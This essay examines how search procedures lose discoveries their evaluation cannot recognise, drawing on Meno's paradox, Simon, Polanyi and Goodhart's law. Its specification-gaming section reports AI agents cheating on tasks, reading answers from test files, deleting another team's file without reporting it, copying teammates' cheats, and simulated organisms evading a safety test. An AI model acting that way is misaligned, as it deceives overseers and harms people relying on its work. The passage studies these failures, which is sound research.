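# Optimising toward a discovery whose evaluation criterion does not yet exist

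## How a search can miss a discovery that its test cannot recognise

A search procedure is any process that generates candidates and uses a score or judgement to decide which to keep and build on. A plant breeder who sows only the seed of last year's best plants is running a search procedure, as is a program that tries thousands of antenna shapes. A scientific field is loosely one too, since its members decide which ideas deserve another year's work. The evaluation function is the rule that scores each candidate, and it is fixed if the search cannot change it.

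An evaluation function is a standard written as a computation, where a standard is whatever a person, a community or a program counts as making a result good. For most purposes, people know roughly what they want and can write enough of it down. The harder case is a discovery whose value depends on a standard that nobody has stated yet. A search may well generate such a discovery and throw it away. This is a missed discovery, a valuable candidate that the standard in use scored low or could not score at all.

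Interest in this problem has grown with AI systems that produce large numbers of research ideas and experiments. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, point out that most of these systems start from a question, a set of variables, an objective and an evaluator that people have chosen in advance. But the problem is older than computers, and an example from cooking can illustrate it.

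Suppose a home baker wants better bread and judges it by height. Every weekend she bakes six loaves with small changes to flour, water and timing, then starts the next weekend from the recipes of the two tallest. One weekend she leaves some dough out overnight by mistake, and it makes a flat, sour, dense loaf that would stay fresh for ten days. It is the shortest of the six, so she drops the recipe. After some months her loaves are very tall. She has measured correctly and followed her rule, but she has never thought to ask how long a loaf keeps, and her family always eats the bread by Monday.

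### Steering and recognition

The baker can use her ruler for both steering and recognition. Steering means choosing where to search next, as when she uses the heights to choose which recipes to vary the following weekend. Recognition means telling that the thing sought has been found. If she has promised herself to stop at fifteen centimetres, she can do this by measuring whether a recipe has reached that height.

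A test can do either of its two jobs, recognising the right answer and guiding the search towards it, without doing the other. A bicycle lock with three dials recognises the right combination perfectly, since it opens at no other. But the 999 wrong combinations all feel alike, so a thief trying them one by one will need about 500 tries on average. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, the thief can settle each dial separately and needs thirty tries at most. The opposite case, guidance without recognition, is just as common. A walker in thick fog who wants the highest hill in the county can always tell which way is up, but at the top of a hill she cannot tell whether there is a higher one a mile away.

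In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described problem solving as generating possible solutions until one satisfies a "problem defining test". They held that intelligence lies in ordering the candidates so that real solutions turn up early. In this account, the test is used only to recognise a solution, while the ordering steers the search. Practical evaluation functions often use a single number for both, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell which has failed when a search goes wrong.

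### The argument in premises

The claim that a search can lose a discovery for good needs a more careful statement than the story about bread provides. Call a worthless candidate a dud. Then:

1. The procedure chooses what to keep by score alone, and breaks ties at random.
2. The evaluation function is fixed.
3. The function gives some discovery and some dud the same score, and it also gives equal scores to whatever the procedure would go on to build from each of them.
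4. So in every round the discovery has exactly the dud's chance of surviving.
5. More computing produces more candidates, but it does not put into the function a distinction that the function lacks.
6. So the procedure can separate the discovery from the dud only by chance, however long it runs.

Lines 4 and 6 follow from the others. Line 5 is easier to see with an example. If 1,000 candidates share a score, one of them is the discovery, and the procedure has room for ten, the discovery survives with probability 1 in 100. With ten times the computing, the search generates 10,000 candidates, ten of them discoveries. If there is still room for only ten, the expected number of discoveries among the survivors is 10 × 10/10,000, or 0.01, the same as before. Adding storage as well would save more discoveries, but each would be kept along with 999 other candidates, with nothing to distinguish it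 from them.

If many duds score higher than the discovery, using extra computing to test more candidates makes the search more likely to discard it. If each dud has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring the discovery, and only the two highest-scoring candidates are kept, the discovery survives about 74 per cent of the time against 99 duds but only about once in 2,000 searches against 999.

Yang and colleagues likewise argue that an AI system for science cannot find a property that its evaluator systematically ignores, and that taking more samples does not distinguish two mechanisms if the observed quantity looks the same under both. They describe an ordinary task as having five fixed parts (the problem, its representation, the objective, the tools and the evaluator) and argue that all of these may have to change in open-ended discovery. They propose letting the system revise even its evaluator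 when evidence suggests that the evaluator is misaligned. This is sensible, but the system would still need a separate standard for deciding what counts as evidence of misalignment.

The argument is narrower than it may look because it depends heavily on the second half of line 3. Two candidates can tie today and still have descendants that score very differently. In that case more computing does help, because following both lineages for long enough will reveal the difference. Line 1 is also open to challenge. A person may look through the discarded candidates with another purpose in mind, or the designer may have the procedure keep a few candidates because they are unlike the rest. A procedure that breaks ties at random will also sometimes keep the right candidate, but it cannot distinguish that candidate from the others it tied with and may well drop it in the next round.

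### Three theories and a measure nobody was using

Suppose a program scores three competing theories by accuracy, the share of measurements each predicts correctly, and keeps the best two in each round to generate new variants. Theory A scores 0.990 and theory B scores 0.995. Theory C is new, and nobody has worked out its details, so it scores 0.970. The program discards C after the first round. Every later theory then descends from A or B, which makes the loss hard to notice.

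Some rounds later a member of the team proposes a further measure: the number of separate phenomena that a theory explains. A and B each explain one. C explained three. The simplest way to combine the two measures is to add a bonus *w* for every phenomenon:

score = accuracy + *w* × (number of phenomena)

C overtakes A as soon as 0.970 + 3*w* is greater than 0.990 + *w*, which happens when *w* passes 0.010. It overtakes B when *w* passes 0.0125. With a bonus of 0.02 the order comes out like this:

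| Theory | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Phenomena explained | Combined score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 2 | 1 | 1.010 | 3 |
| B | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 1.015 | 2 |
| C | 0.970 | 3 | 3 | 1.030 | 1 |

The last row shows what an onlooker with a full record would see. The program no longer has C. When the team adds the new measure, A and B each gain 0.02, so their order doesn't change. A careful colleague who tests the measure on the surviving theories will find that it makes no difference and reasonably recommend leaving it out. The early loss of C removed the case that would have shown the measure to be useful. Unless somebody kept an archive of rejected theories, or the program happens to generate C again, the data will not show the mistake.

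The example is contrived, and its arithmetic shows only that the ranking depends on the standard. Somebody could invent a measure that favours any theory, such as the number of vowels in its name, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer breadth to vowels. Breadth has a better claim because, on the historian Thomas Kuhn's account, it is one of the values scientists use to choose between theories. A thought experiment also counts against relying on accuracy alone. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still be dissatisfied, because scientists would want to understand how the oracle reached its predictions.

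### Misleading scores, known proxies and missing standards

The figures for A, B and C fit three quite different stories, and the remedies differ with the story.

Suppose accuracy is all that anyone wants, and A and B have no room left for improvement, while each round of work on C would halve its errors. C's accuracy would rise from 0.970 to 0.985, then 0.9925, then 0.99625, overtaking B after three rounds. The final test is sound and everybody agrees on it, but current accuracy is a poor guide to which candidate will become the most accurate. People who study search algorithms call this deception, meaning that following the score leads away from the goal, and they usually demonstrate it with robots in mazes. The crude early version of C is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable. The team needs patience or some way of protecting immature candidates, but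 no one will have trouble recognising the mature theory once it exists.

Alternatively, the team may have wanted broad theories all along and used accuracy because a program could compute it overnight. In that case accuracy was a known proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they really want. The gap between the two also allows specification gaming, in which a system scores high on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research done jointly by people and AI agents, lists proxy optimisation among five recurring ways in which such work fails. Proxy optimisation can do a great deal of damage, but any team member who looked through the discarded theories would immediately recognise C as worth keeping, because the team already knows the better standard and just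 hasn't written it into the program.

In the remaining story, nobody thinks of counting the phenomena together, so the team lacks a standard for recognising the discovery. Someone can enter the figure 3 for theory C in the table only after seeing that three phenomena from three different textbooks are all cases for one theory. Without that idea, a team member who looked through the discarded theories would see only that C has an accuracy of 0.970 and makes some odd claims about other fields, and would discard it again.

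The problem arises in full only when the standard is missing. When a score is misleading, the eventual test is available, and when a score is a known proxy, someone could at least apply a better test. Liang and colleagues come close to this distinction when they sort scientific work by how settled its criteria are. They write that routine puzzle-solving has accepted goals and accepted ways of judging success, whereas in exploratory work that looks for new concepts, the goals, assumptions and criteria of validation may all be unstable. Their scheme classifies projects and doesn't measure how often this happens.

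Real cases move between these conditions over time, and Krenn and Champion describe one. Krenn's programs design experiments in quantum optics. In 2017 one of them found a new way to entangle photons, but people usually needed weeks to learn why such a design worked. Around 2019 his group began to ask how AI could yield understanding as well as designs, and immediately got stuck because they could not consistently say what scientific understanding was. A definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks allowed them to proceed. It holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The group then built an algorithm, Theseus, that represents experiments as graphs and prunes them until a person can see why the design works. After it solved one problem about entangled qubits,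 the researchers immediately saw the underlying structure and extended it to higher dimensions themselves.

These physicists found a standard they had lacked in a verbal definition from outside their field, and it changed what their program searched for. However, they could not turn it into a score. Krenn and Champion report that the definition's clause about doing without exact calculation is hard to apply to an algorithm. They converted the definition into a criterion based on teaching, related to the Turing test, but found that this criterion does not scale.

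In a project called SciMuse, more than a hundred research group leaders of the Max Planck Society rated ideas that an AI system had generated. The collection has since passed 4,000 rated ideas, but Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. The leaders can evidently recognise interest well enough to rate it, but there is no explicit statement of what they are recognising. An evaluation function trained on the ratings might predict the next rating quite well, but it would be a proxy for the present taste of these particular scientists. An idea whose interest depends on a concept they do not yet have would presumably get low marks from both the function and the leaders.

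### Meno's paradox and Simon's reply

The oldest known form of the problem is in Plato's *Meno*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates and Meno are trying to say what virtue is. After several of Meno's definitions fail, he asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. A person cannot search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

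Meno's own version of the paradox concerns both jobs of an evaluation function. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, reads it as a challenge to the explanatory definitions Socrates had been demanding. On this reading, Meno argues that people can neither propose nor recognise such definitions under Socrates' strict requirements. Fordham University's page on the dialogue, *Meno's Paradox*, illustrates the recognition problem with the chiliagon. Someone who does not know what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether it has a thousand angles or a thousand and one, even when given both answers.

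The usual diagnosis is that the dilemma relies on two senses of "know". According to a Wabash Center text, a person can know the question without knowing the answer, and so can still search for it. The same text accepts that there is a deeper problem than this ambiguity. One way to put it is that a question helps someone recognise an answer only to the extent that it already specifies what would count as one. "What are the factors of this number?" specifies this completely, while "What is virtue?" hardly does. Socrates responded with a story in which the soul learns by remembering what it knew before birth. *The Possibility of Inquiry* (Fine, 2014) explains Plato's answer mainly through the difference between knowledge and true belief. A true belief about virtue could guide a search for its definition without being that definition.

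The modern argument began with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that the web page *more Meno* reproduces, he accepted that the dilemma holds for any knowledge that people can state clearly. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you do not, you cannot expect to find anything. But people have been solving hard problems for thousands of years, so Polanyi concluded that "we can know things, and important things, that we cannot tell".

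Critics attacked the first half of the dilemma. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that Polanyi's version of the paradox can be resolved without appealing to unstated knowledge. Herbert Simon agreed, and in *Discussion* (Simon 1977), a reprint of his 1976 note, he credits Bradie with finding the false premise, "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". Bradie had refuted this premise with an example. Simon wanted a general explanation, so he set out to describe the conditions under which the premise fails.

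The main point of the reply is that a test can exist before anyone has a solution. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone who can multiply knows what they are looking for, in the sense that they can check any proposed pair in a minute, but most people would still have to work out the answer, which is 83 and 97.

Simon had already given a less formal version in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he distinguishes state descriptions, such as blueprints, from process descriptions, such as recipes. "All points at an equal distance from a given point" is a state description of a circle, and "rotate a compass with one arm fixed" is a process description. People pose a problem, he writes, by giving the state description of its solution, and then try to find a process that produces it. They recognise success by comparing the outcome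 with the original description. This explains how they can recognise a solution that is new to them, without any theory of remembering.

This convincingly answers the claim that all search is absurd. It also fits the case of a misleading score very well, because the blueprint is complete and the only difficulty is that the path to the solution passes through unpromising candidates. That is a problem of the order in which candidates are tried, which Newell and Simon put at the centre of intelligence. The reply partly fits the case of a known proxy, since somebody has the right blueprint even though the program uses a simpler one.

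Simon's explanation does not cover the missing standard, because it assumes that the searcher has the test from the start. The General Problem Solver, a program that he and his colleagues wrote in the late 1950s, explicitly needed a description of the solved state, or a test for it, before it could begin. The Turing lecture used the phrase "problem *defining* test", and on this account there is not yet a problem where there is no test. Simon thought that much of science follows the same pattern. Given a description of some natural phenomenon, the scientist looks for the differential equations of a process that would produce it. The test of each of the three theories is then whether its equations reproduce the phenomenon, which is what the accuracy column of the table shows, and by that test C deserves to lose. For C to win, somebody must first write a different description, one that includes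 the three phenomena together, and Simon's explanation starts after that has happened.

A defender of Simon can answer that drawing the blueprint is problem solving too. Simon himself argued this in a later essay, *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, which counts formulating problems and inventing representations among the scientist's tasks. But a search among blueprints needs a test for blueprints. A rough one might do, such as whether a new formulation makes several old puzzles easier. Simon's reply works if scientists always have some general test of this sort. If they sometimes lack one, Meno's question about recognition applies to blueprints too. The disagreement between Simon and Polanyi seems to depend on whether scientists always have such a test, which Simon's original argument does not settle.

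An existing test can pick out a better method before anyone understands why it is better. Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* quotes the educational psychologist Carl Bereiter on a child who adds by counting and comes to see that adding three to four doesn't require counting up to four again. Bereiter asked how the child could recognise this without already understanding that "4" stands for the size of the whole group, an idea more advanced than the shortcut it is supposed to explain. But the child might try the shortcut out of impatience and find that it gives the same totals in less time. If so, the child can prefer it for giving the right answer quickly, which the child already cares about, and understand why it works later. It is therefore worth checking whether a standard already in use would have favoured a candidate, had somebody applied it, before concluding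 that a standard is missing.

### Polanyi's tacit foreknowledge

Polanyi argues that the searcher has something like a test but cannot put it into words. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he denies that any rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and adds that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting the proposed solution either. The scientist begins with a vague intimation of a hidden coherence in the facts, which guides the work even though its content is elusive. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes, Polanyi offers this as his solution to the *Meno*. A "gradient of deepening coherence" shows the investigator where to start, which way to turn, and eventually when to stop and claim a discovery, so the same faculty both guides the search and recognises the discovery.

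Polanyi's evidence comes mostly from perception. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but cannot say how. Medical students learn over several weeks to read lung X-rays, though no teacher can fully put the skill into words. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock after those syllables but, when asked, could not identify them. Another psychologist, Charles Eriksen, disputed the finding for years and, according to Polanyi, eventually confirmed it.

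This is decent evidence that people can apply a test they are unable to state, and the Max Planck ratings look like another example. It is much weaker evidence of foreknowledge. The subjects learned from the shocks which syllables mattered, and a teacher who knows the diagnosis corrects the medical student. Nobody can correct a scientist who is trying to sense a coherence that no one has seen. Polanyi argues that if there is learning without awareness, there must be discovery without awareness, since discovery is only learning from nature. But scientists do not always get such feedback from nature, or get it only long afterwards.

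The argument in premises also applies to feelings. If a worthless theory produces the same sense of deepening coherence as a true one, a scientist who relies on that sense alone can tell them apart only by chance, just as a program would. Polanyi accepted that an intimation may be false, and he described scientific intuition as an everyday skill for guessing "with a chance of guessing right". A person's advantage over a fixed evaluation function is that their sense of what is coherent can change as they work.

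In another essay of the same year, *The Creative Imagination*, Polanyi asked on what grounds people can change the standards of coherence by which they judge, and how values they have chosen for themselves can have any authority over them. His answer is that the imagination deliberately reaches beyond what is known, and that this prompts intuition to move spontaneously towards a deeper coherence. This is plausible as psychology, but it gives a colleague no way to tell a new standard from a whim. Polanyi relies on time instead. He wrote that to hold a theory true is to expect it to go on revealing itself in consequences that nobody has yet thought of, and a whim presumably would not keep doing that. But those consequences can appear only if somebody has already decided to keep the theory.

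## Specification gaming compared with missed discoveries

In specification gaming, a search keeps something worthless because it scored high. A missed discovery is the opposite error, where the search drops something valuable because it scored low. Doctors make the same two errors when they treat a healthy patient or send a sick one home.

Specification gaming is easier to notice than a missed discovery. Whoever runs a search will eventually use or publish the top candidate, and if it is worthless, they have a good chance of finding out. Hardly anyone goes through the rejects, where a missed discovery would be. This is probably why there are long catalogues of examples and a body of theory on gaming, but much less of either on missed discoveries.

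### A boat race without a finish

The standard example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

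The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a wide circle there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that for someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, exploiting a loophole is as good as any other way of earning reward. They also warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the scoring rule can do more harm as algorithms improve.

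### Why the highest scorers carry extra error

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Write

score = value + error

where value is what people want and error is everything else that moves the score. Let a white die stand for a candidate's value and a black die for its error, so that the total is its score. Over all 36 possible throws, the black die averages 3.5. Among the six throws that total ten or more, it averages 5.33. A high total usually needs help from both dice, so anyone who selects high totals also selects for luck on the black one.

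The white die averages 5.33 in those throws as well, so the selection is still worth making. But suppose the black die has a 60 in place of its 6. The six highest totals now all include the 60, and in those throws the white die averages only 3.5, no better than in throws picked at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of heavy optimisation depends critically on how the largest errors are distributed. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the score further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The boat looks like an example of the strong form, since it can keep circling only by not finishing the race.

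With the unaltered dice, a white six can never total less than seven, so random error of this size cannot put the best candidates near the bottom. An excellent candidate can score very badly, and so be missed, only if the errors are large compared with the values or the evaluator is systematically wrong about candidates of that kind.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set out four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart:

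- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, as with the dice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal: selection moves candidates into a region where the old relationship fails. A wind gauge may read low above its design limit, so a link between readings and damage that held in ordinary weather breaks down in a storm.
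- Causal: somebody acts on the measure in a way that cuts its connection with the goal, like a teacher who raises students' test scores by altering them.
- Adversarial: other people or programs with different goals exploit the measure. The usual story, possibly a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law all assume that a goal exists. They write the goal as a function G that gives every possible state a value, even though the person in charge cannot see G and has to act on a proxy. If the standard for judging a discovery does not exist yet, nobody yet intends the goal that would make the discovery valuable, so there is no G for the proxy to diverge from. This may be why the scheme does not cover missed discoveries.

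### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers were already training such models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

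One method was best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. The curve fitted the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's original output (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The team proposed the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by extending the search to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores.

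The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the error was independent noise of a well-behaved kind. With such noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore inferred that the noise was of some other kind or that another of the four Goodhart effects was at work.

These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the exact constants matter little now. The experiment's design matters more, because the team could see the decline only by comparing the proxy's scores with the gold model's. With only the proxy, the team would have seen its score improve and had no reason to stop.

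### How often current agents cheat

More recent work studies how AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, cheat on those tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

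The company ran each variant only five times, and the uncertainty is considerable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a headline figure of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8. In one of the cheats it describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

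Rates also vary with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80 per cent of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

A cybersecurity benchmark is a real counterpart to the dice. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Without those passes the average success rate was 26.1 per cent. Explicit warnings reduced cheating considerably, but four models cheated more when warned.

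Nobody can compile a matching table for missed discoveries until the later standard exists, because counting them requires that standard.

### A thousand candidates and a stricter audit

Suppose an engineering team wants a cheap water filter. A program generates 1,000 designs and scores each by how much clean water it delivers per day in a simulation. Ten designs are good filters and 969 are duds. Another twenty are exploits, which score well only because of quirks in the simulated water and would fail on a real tap. The last is a mediocre filter whose flow drops sharply when the water contains lead. Some years later somebody will realise that this makes it a very cheap lead detector, but the team hasn't thought of looking for one.

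The 40 highest-scoring designs go forward: the 20 exploits, the ten good filters, the one odd design and nine duds that scored fairly well. The exploits were 2 per cent of all designs but are half the shortlist. If there had been only 20 places, the exploits would have filled them all because they score highest, so gaming can itself push good candidates out.

The team now audits the shortlist. An engineer marks each design from 0 to 10 for suspicion, according to how much its result depends on details of the test water that should not matter to a filter. The team can then choose how strict to be:

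| Audit | Exploits left | Good filters left | Duds left | Odd filter | Exploits' share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 9 | kept | 50% |
| Reject marks of 8 or more | 8 | 10 | 9 | kept | 29% |
| Reject marks of 5 or more | 2 | 9 | 7 | rejected | 11% |
| Reject marks of 3 or more | 0 | 7 | 5 | rejected | 0% |

The odd filter gets a 6 because its result depends on what is in the water. Rejecting marks of 5 or more looks like the best choice, since it removes 18 of the 20 exploits and loses one good filter.

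A careful manager might check whether the audit was too strict by asking a second engineer to examine the 22 rejects. The engineer would find 18 exploits, one good filter that the audit wrongly rejected, and three duds. One of those three is the lead detector, so she would count its rejection among the audit's successes.

The team could reinstate two of the 22 rejects at random as a precaution. This would have a one in eleven chance of recovering the odd filter and would bring back 1.6 exploits on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the odd filter is, which nobody on the team can yet say.

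The loss is avoidable here because it comes from the audit treating an unexplained result as a sign of cheating. A rule against particular acts would be less likely to reject odd candidates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model's behaviour as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, which leaves room for strange but permitted methods. AISI monitors for cheating with a language model, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms. It accepts that the monitor may miss some cheats and treats its counts as lower bounds.

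Keeping rejected candidates for later searches is an obvious precaution against missed discoveries, but it can also give some agents cheats to imitate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The reviewer had correctly recognised the cheat, but the record of it continued to influence the other agents.

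### Why the remedies differ

Someone who watches the boat circling its lagoon knows immediately that something is wrong, because she still has the standard that the points stood in for. The designer then has to put that standard into the score. Krakovna and colleagues show how with a Lego task in which a robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot turned the block upside down. A designer could write a fuller specification without discovering anything about stacking, by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

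OpenAI suggested more general fixes: letting the program learn from human demonstrations, having people rate its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it learns a common-sense idea of what a race is for. All of these give the program a standard that people already have.

In the water filter example, the same repairs would make matters slightly worse for the lead detector, because an evaluator that matches the current standard more closely rejects the detector more reliably. Engineers who demonstrate good designs will demonstrate good filters, and if they rate the detector, they will give it a low mark. A reward learned from earlier filter projects will favour the goals of those projects.

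One objection is that designers do not fully have the standard in cases of gaming either. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems of giving a machine values. But a designer who cannot write down what she wants may still recognise it, which is often enough to deal with an exploit. A hiring committee that relies on citation counts can still read the papers, and the programmers of Eurisko, a 1980s discovery program, could tell that a rule that took credit for other rules' successes was worthless.

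Gaming can also fool the people who judge success. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, so the human evaluator thought it was grasping the ball. A second camera would have exposed the trick because the evaluator knew what grasping is, but another camera would not have shown the filter team that it had a lead detector.

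### Move 37 and the surprises of digital evolution

An exploit and a discovery can look much the same at first, because either can score highly in a program's evaluation while seeming bizarre to people. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert onlookers and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put this move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the upturned Lego block at the other, and say there is no objective way to distinguish exploits from discoveries.

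That seems too pessimistic about these two examples. The rules of Go decide who has won, and anyone can see that nothing is resting on the blue block. The difficulty is real while the game is still going on, and if a Go master could have vetoed strange moves, AlphaGo might never have played this one. But the move did not need a new standard, because AlphaGo already evaluated moves by their chances of winning, which the experts cared about too. The experts' sense of a normal move misled them, and they only had to wait for the end of the game to find that out.

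Digital evolution, in which researchers breed programs or simulated creatures by copying, mutation and selection, has harder cases. But Karl Sims's 1994 experiment was ordinary gaming, because he knew what he wanted. He rewarded virtual creatures for reaching a target, expecting them to walk or crawl, and got tall, rigid creatures that reached it by falling over. He then made taller creatures start farther away.

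An experiment in 2011 is more ambiguous. The experimenters wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so they tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too quickly. Some organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "played dead" there. When the experimenters removed the cues that made the test recognisable, new mutants played dead at random and sometimes passed. This was an exploit in the planned experiment because it defeated the safeguard, but a biologist interested in how living things escape detection might have considered it an important discovery.

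Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), found that researchers in their field usually treated such surprises as a nuisance. They fixed the bug, changed the experiment and told the story over drinks or in a talk. The paper's organisers asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They judged the anecdotes by a different standard from the one used in the original experiments, because they wanted evidence that evolution inside a computer can be creative, meaning that it produces things both new and effective.

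By that standard, some of the field's failed experiments became findings. But a creature that exploits a simulator bug may reveal nothing except the bug. The collection is also a poor guide to how much the field has discarded, because people remember and share funny cases of cheating, while a strange design that merely scored badly would have given them no story to submit.

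## Robots in a maze and pictures bred by the public

A strange design that is far from the goal is more likely to survive if the program does not score designs by how close they come to it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) left the goal out of selection entirely. Their program rewarded designs only for behaving differently from earlier ones, and in nearly every run it solved a maze that goal-directed search usually fails to solve.

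Lehman and Stanley wanted a way round deception, where following the score leads away from the goal. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull her fingers out. She has to begin by pushing them together, a stepping stone that looks like a step back if she measures progress by how far apart her fingers are. Lehman and Stanley suggest as a rule of thumb that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious, because it is harder to write a score that rewards the right intermediate steps.

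### How novelty search works

Each candidate in the maze experiment was a small neural network that drove a simulated robot. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that detected the direction of the goal. An existing algorithm, NEAT, bred the networks. It starts with very simple networks, makes altered copies of the high scorers, and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so later networks can be more complicated than early ones.

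In the ordinary version of the experiment, a robot's score (its "fitness") depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Novelty search kept NEAT exactly as it was and replaced the score. It works like this:

1. Run the robot and record a description of its behaviour. In the maze, this was simply the place where the robot stopped.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds earlier robots whose behaviour was unusual when it first appeared.
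3. Find the *k* most similar behaviours and average their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is above a set threshold, add the robot to the archive.
5. Breed the next networks from those with the highest averages.

The average in step 3 is called sparseness, and the formula is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where x is the new behaviour, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest and so on. The researchers choose both *k* and the distance measure to suit the task.

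Suppose *k* is 3. One robot stops in a dead end right beside the goal, where earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away from it, so its sparseness is 2. Another stops in a remote corner, and its nearest neighbours are 20, 25 and 30 units away, so its sparseness is 25. The program breeds from the robot in the corner, although it is much further from the goal. Once a few more robots have stopped in that corner, the next one to arrive there will score about as badly as the one in the dead end. (Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze, which changes the figures but not the principle.)

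Novelty search scores behaviours against an archive using a fixed formula. The search changes the archive as it runs, so the same behaviour scores lower each time it recurs, which is how the search gets out of dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a program without a goal need not wander for ever, because there are far fewer distinguishable behaviours than there are networks. Many different networks, for example, steer the robot into the same wall. They also tried novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot. After such a robot has fallen over in every simple way, it can do something new only by staying upright for longer. Novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those bred to cover distance.

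### Three solutions and thirty-nine

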